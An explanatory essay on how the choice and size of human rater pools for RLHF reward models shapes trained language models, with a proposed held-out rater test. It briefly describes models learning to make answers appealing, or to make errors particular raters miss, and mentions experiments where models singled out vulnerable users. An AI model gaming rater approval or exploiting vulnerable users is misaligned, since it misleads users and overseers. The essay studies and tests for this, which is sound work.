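OpenAI used a pool of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022. It picked them partly for agreeing with its own researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. Selecting for agreement makes a pool more reliable, but also more uniform than its mix of nationalities suggests.

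In the same period, Anthropic chose its crowdworkers by how well they wrote, without checking whether they agreed with its researchers. The two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. If the work was equally concentrated among the 115 raters in the published collection, HH-RLHF, that would be equivalent to about 31 people contributing equally.

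Newer pools are much larger. The chip maker Nvidia used about 200 raters, all in the United States, for *HelpSteer* (2023). For its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), two outside firms recruited more than 6,400 people. The table compares some published pools.

| Data | Raters | Location | Average work per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Mostly the US and Asia | 830 ranked prompts |
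| HH-RLHF | 115 | Mostly the US | 1,470 comparisons |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 countries | 18 comparisons |
| HelpSteer3 | Over 6,400 | 77 countries or regions | About 19 ratings |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Five countries | 65 comparisons |

The number of countries in a rater pool can be a misleading measure of its diversity. For HelpSteer3's general prompts, 57% of the raters were in the United States, 17% in Britain and 11% in Canada. Measured by the sum of the squared shares, that is as concentrated as an even split between 2.7 countries. Community Alignment covers only five countries, but two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and 2,215 of its raters form subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

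The firm that manages the raters may also matter. Wang and colleagues found that raters from Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while raters from Translated more often called it slightly better. They suspect the two groups were trained differently, though Translated's raters also judged different prompts, which may have been easier.

Developers can also filter out differences of taste after collecting ratings. For each HelpSteer3 comparison, Nvidia kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89. *Diverging Preferences* reports 0.27 for MultiPref, which has four ratings for every pair of answers. Some of the ratings Nvidia discarded were surely careless, but the filter can't distinguish careless raters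 from those with unusual tastes.

A diverse pool of raters is also of little use if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used an AI judge to simulate raters with a consistent preference, such as for traditional over secular values. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, training barely moved a model towards the preferred values, and its answers beat the original model's only about half the time. When one model was asked to write four answers representing diverse values, the win rate after training rose to between 70 and 90%.

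### Learning the habits of particular people

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether language models learn the habits of the people who produce their data. A few prolific crowdworkers had written most of the test questions and sentence pairs in the three datasets they used. On one dataset, the science quiz OpenBookQA, adding the identity of each question's writer to the model's input raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. The model could also often identify the most prolific writers from the text alone.

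The researchers then left some writers out of the training data. On OpenBookQA questions from five unfamiliar writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection of the same size. To check whether these questions were just harder, the researchers ran a related test with the most prolific writers, moving a few of each person's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliarity accounted for much of the problem. The effect was small or absent in the largest collection, with 400,000 examples from 380 people.

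These people wrote text, which shows a person's style in every sentence. A rater only chooses between answers, so a reward model has much less to learn from. In OpenAI's test, reward models were only 2.8 points less accurate on contractors whose choices weren't in their training data.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports a similarly modest effect. A language model predicted a person's judgements after reading earlier judgements by either that person or another rater. On questions of harmlessness, it made no difference whose judgements the model read when it saw only one. When it saw eight, accuracy was 50.1% with the person's own and 46.0% with the other rater's. But on the harmlessness items where at least two of three raters agreed, always guessing the person's most common label was slightly more accurate than the model. Raters may therefore differ partly in which labels they tend to use.

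The choice of raters affects the finished model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, trained models on the preferences of different social groups, and found that the models behaved differently. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that existing reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly on controversial topics. This is weaker evidence about raters, because a reward model also inherits opinions from the language model it is built on.

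### The held-out rater test

A developer can measure how far a model has learned its raters' particular tastes by keeping some raters out of training. The test has five steps.

1. Record an anonymous identifier for every rater, along with their country, language, expertise and the firm that recruited them.
2. Set aside some people from every group, and also set aside at least one whole group.
3. Train the reward model and the language model on the remaining raters' judgements only.
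4. Ask the training raters, the held-out people and the held-out group to compare the new model's answers with the old model's. Everyone sees the same new prompts and doesn't know which model wrote which answer.
5. Check the same answers for correctness, using an answer key or experts who have all the evidence.

If approval rises more among the training raters than among the held-out raters, the model has learned tastes particular to the training pool. If approval rises equally in both groups but correctness doesn't improve, the model's answers have probably become more appealing to raters in general. Counting the wrong answers each group accepts also helps, because a rise only among the training raters means the model has learned to make errors that those raters in particular miss.

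Testing needs to include whole groups left out of training, because new people from the same group share that group's tastes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second set of raters who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. They preferred the new model's answers about as strongly as the original contractors did, but they came from the same recruitment firms, so it is unclear whether they represented new groups. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) uses a stricter design for predicting what people find offensive. It holds out one group on each of several dimensions, including everyone from Brazil and everyone aged 50 or over.

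Differences in consistency can distort a comparison between two sets of raters. OpenAI's second set of raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original contractors. A model's answers can win more often among the more consistent raters even if both sets have the same tastes. Asking some raters to judge a few pairs of answers again would show how much of a gap in win rates is noise.

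The test needs many people. Suppose the pool is a single group that prefers the new model's answers 60% of the time. The table shows the win rate the pool formula predicts in an unrelated group, and the sample needed in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| ρ | Win rate in the held-out group | Independent judgements per set | People per set, with 20 judgements each |
|---|---|---|---|
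| 0.5 | 55.1% | 1,600 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 57.0% | 4,400 | 430 |
| 0.9 | 59.0% | 40,000 | 3,900 |

The last column assumes that 5% of the variance in judgements comes from differences between people, so 20 judgements from one person give about as much information as 10 independent ones. Collecting more judgements from each person soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.7, the test needs at least 220 people per set however many judgements each person makes, so a pool of 40 is far too small. Testing on a single held-out group also shows only how the model does with that group, and another group might react differently.

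### Experts or a wider range of people

Experts and crowdworkers sometimes prefer different answers. MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of answers, and according to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two experts with a relevant graduate degree judged each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners in 9.2% of those pairs.

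Despite this, both pools ranked the six models that wrote the answers in the same order. Jha estimates an 86% chance that a ranking of ten models would change with the pool. Rankings average over thousands of answers, whereas a reward model learns from each comparison, so a stable ranking doesn't show that two pools would train the same model.

Using experts doesn't remove disagreement. Across all of MultiPref, the two experts who rated each pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. The dataset has no answer key, so nobody knows how often the experts were right when the crowdworkers disagreed with them.

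The following example uses invented figures to compare the two ways of improving a pool. Suppose correctness accounts for 30% of the variance in ordinary raters' scores, shared appeal for 40% and group taste for 30%. For experts, the figures are 60%, 10% and 30%. The table shows how much picking the highest-scored of ten answers improves correctness, in standard deviations.

| Pool | One group | Ten groups |
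|---|---|---|
| Ordinary raters | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Experts | 1.19 | 1.40 |

When a question has a correct answer, expertise among raters improves correctness more than diversity does, and having both is best. Questions of taste have no correct answer, so a panel of experts is just another group with its own preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that for these questions developers should choose raters who reflect the diversity of the people the model will serve.

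Developers can therefore match raters to the prompt. For HelpSteer3, Nvidia required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for each language. But 59% of the science raters were in the United States. Their shared background matters little when they check a chemistry calculation, but it could affect how they rate an answer about whether a technology is worth its risks.

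The choice of pool still matters when an AI judge replaces human raters. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. One possible reason is that the judges' training data came mostly from crowdworkers, but Jha could not test this.

### More ratings or more answers

With a fixed budget, a developer can collect one rating for each of many answers or several ratings for each of fewer. Suppose the budget pays for N ratings, with r of them on each answer. When the developer estimates an average, such as how much raters like headings, the error variance is

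(r × variance between answers + variance of a single rating's noise) / N

This is smallest at r = 1, so for learning average tastes, it is better to have more answers rated than to collect more ratings of the same answers. OpenAI had only one contractor judge most InstructGPT comparisons, to save money.

With only one rating per answer, however, you can't tell whether raters disagree. *Diverging Preferences* found that raters diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, another Nvidia collection. A sensible compromise is to collect one rating for most answers and many for a sample. Community Alignment does this, with at least ten raters on 2,582 of its prompts. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements of every item, which shows disagreement in detail but covers far fewer requests for the same money.

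Collecting several ratings per comparison is most useful if the developer keeps the vote split. A majority label treats a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote. Training on the share of votes instead puts the score gap for a 2–1 split near 0.69, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that two thirds of raters will prefer the higher-scored response. In the study with American and German raters, preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did.

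A close vote between two answers can mean either that they are equally good or that people feel strongly in opposite directions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models to predict both an answer's average score and how much its scores vary. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The researchers solved this by adding rough labels for whether each answer passed a low and a high standard of quality. Their method beat the alternatives on four datasets with split votes. But the rough labels came from AI judges and other reward models, so some of the improvement may reflect those systems' judgement.

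### Using rater identity without revealing it

Developers need a record of who gave each rating, even if the language model should not have access to it. Jha wanted to compare pools of raters in four datasets but could do so in only two, because HelpSteer2 did not identify its raters and no two people in PRISM had rated the same answer.

A reward model trained with each rater's group as an input can predict every group's score for an answer. The developer can then average these predictions with any weights and train the language model on the result. This corrects for an unbalanced pool without recruiting more raters. The language model also gets no information about who is judging, which is the kind of information that let models single out vulnerable users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

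Reweighting increases chance error. Suppose a group makes up 50 of 1,000 raters but 25% of the model's users. Giving its ratings a quarter of the total weight leaves as much chance error as a pool of about 540 people whose makeup matched that of the users. Reweighting also can't represent the preferences of a group that has no raters in the pool.

Group labels may also predict less than developers expect. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier system that predicted individual ratings better than a text-only model, but adding demographic information did not improve its predictions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly American and British, chose which action was better in various scenarios. Their overall inclination towards each personality trait was similar across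 nationalities, ages and genders. Groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios, so this similarity is only weak evidence that ρ is high.

Fitting a separate model to each group of raters makes the fullest use of their identities, but each model then learns from only part of the data, so this makes sense only for groups that differ substantially. A shared model with a small adjustable part, like the one in PRISM-X, reduces this problem. Telling a reward model which group to represent is easier still, but Elle found that such prompts were not enough to correct the mismatch with the group's opinions.

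### Paying for slower judgements

A larger pool can't fix errors that raters share, so the money may be better spent on giving each rater more time and evidence. In the earlier example, hurried raters accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while raters who can check accept 80% and 10%. If half the answers are right, a developer needs about five times as many hurried judgements to detect the same difference in accuracy between two models. If a hurried judgement takes three minutes and a checked one takes 15, the total cost would therefore be about the same.

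Slower judgements are still better value, because hurried raters approve of half the wrong answers no matter how many judgements they make. At $50 an hour, within the $28 to $90 that Community Alignment's raters earned, a 15-minute judgement costs $12.50. That would be too much to spend on judging a light poem. Some checks take much less time. Finding a dead link takes seconds, and Nvidia's raters could search the web and had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

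### Giving different groups different answers

On questions of taste and value, a developer may want a model to learn how groups of people differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If 60% prefer the secular answer, a model that gives it to everyone disappoints the other 40%, even though it could easily have written what they wanted. The extra approval from tailoring then reflects a real benefit to those users, without making the answer less correct.

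Such differences are common. The same researchers wrote answers to everyday requests that reflected different values, then asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between them. People's choices varied widely within each country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

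The variation within countries is also an argument against tailoring answers by nationality. A model that assumed every Brazilian wanted a religious answer would often be wrong and would offend some users. A better approach is to let users say what they want, or to offer both kinds of comfort when their preference is unclear. Asking also leaves the choice to users, while a model that infers their values may get them wrong without users knowing why they got a particular answer.

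Developers should first check that a difference between groups reflects what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Both raters may answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. Developers should then clarify the instructions rather than build a separate model for each reading of the word.

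Many requests mix values with facts. People who disagree about public transport may reasonably want different arguments about a fare increase, but a rise from $2.00 to $2.50 is 25% for all of them. A developer who tailors answers to different groups can compare the factual claims in each group's version. If those claims contradict each other, at least one group is getting a wrong answer because its members like it.
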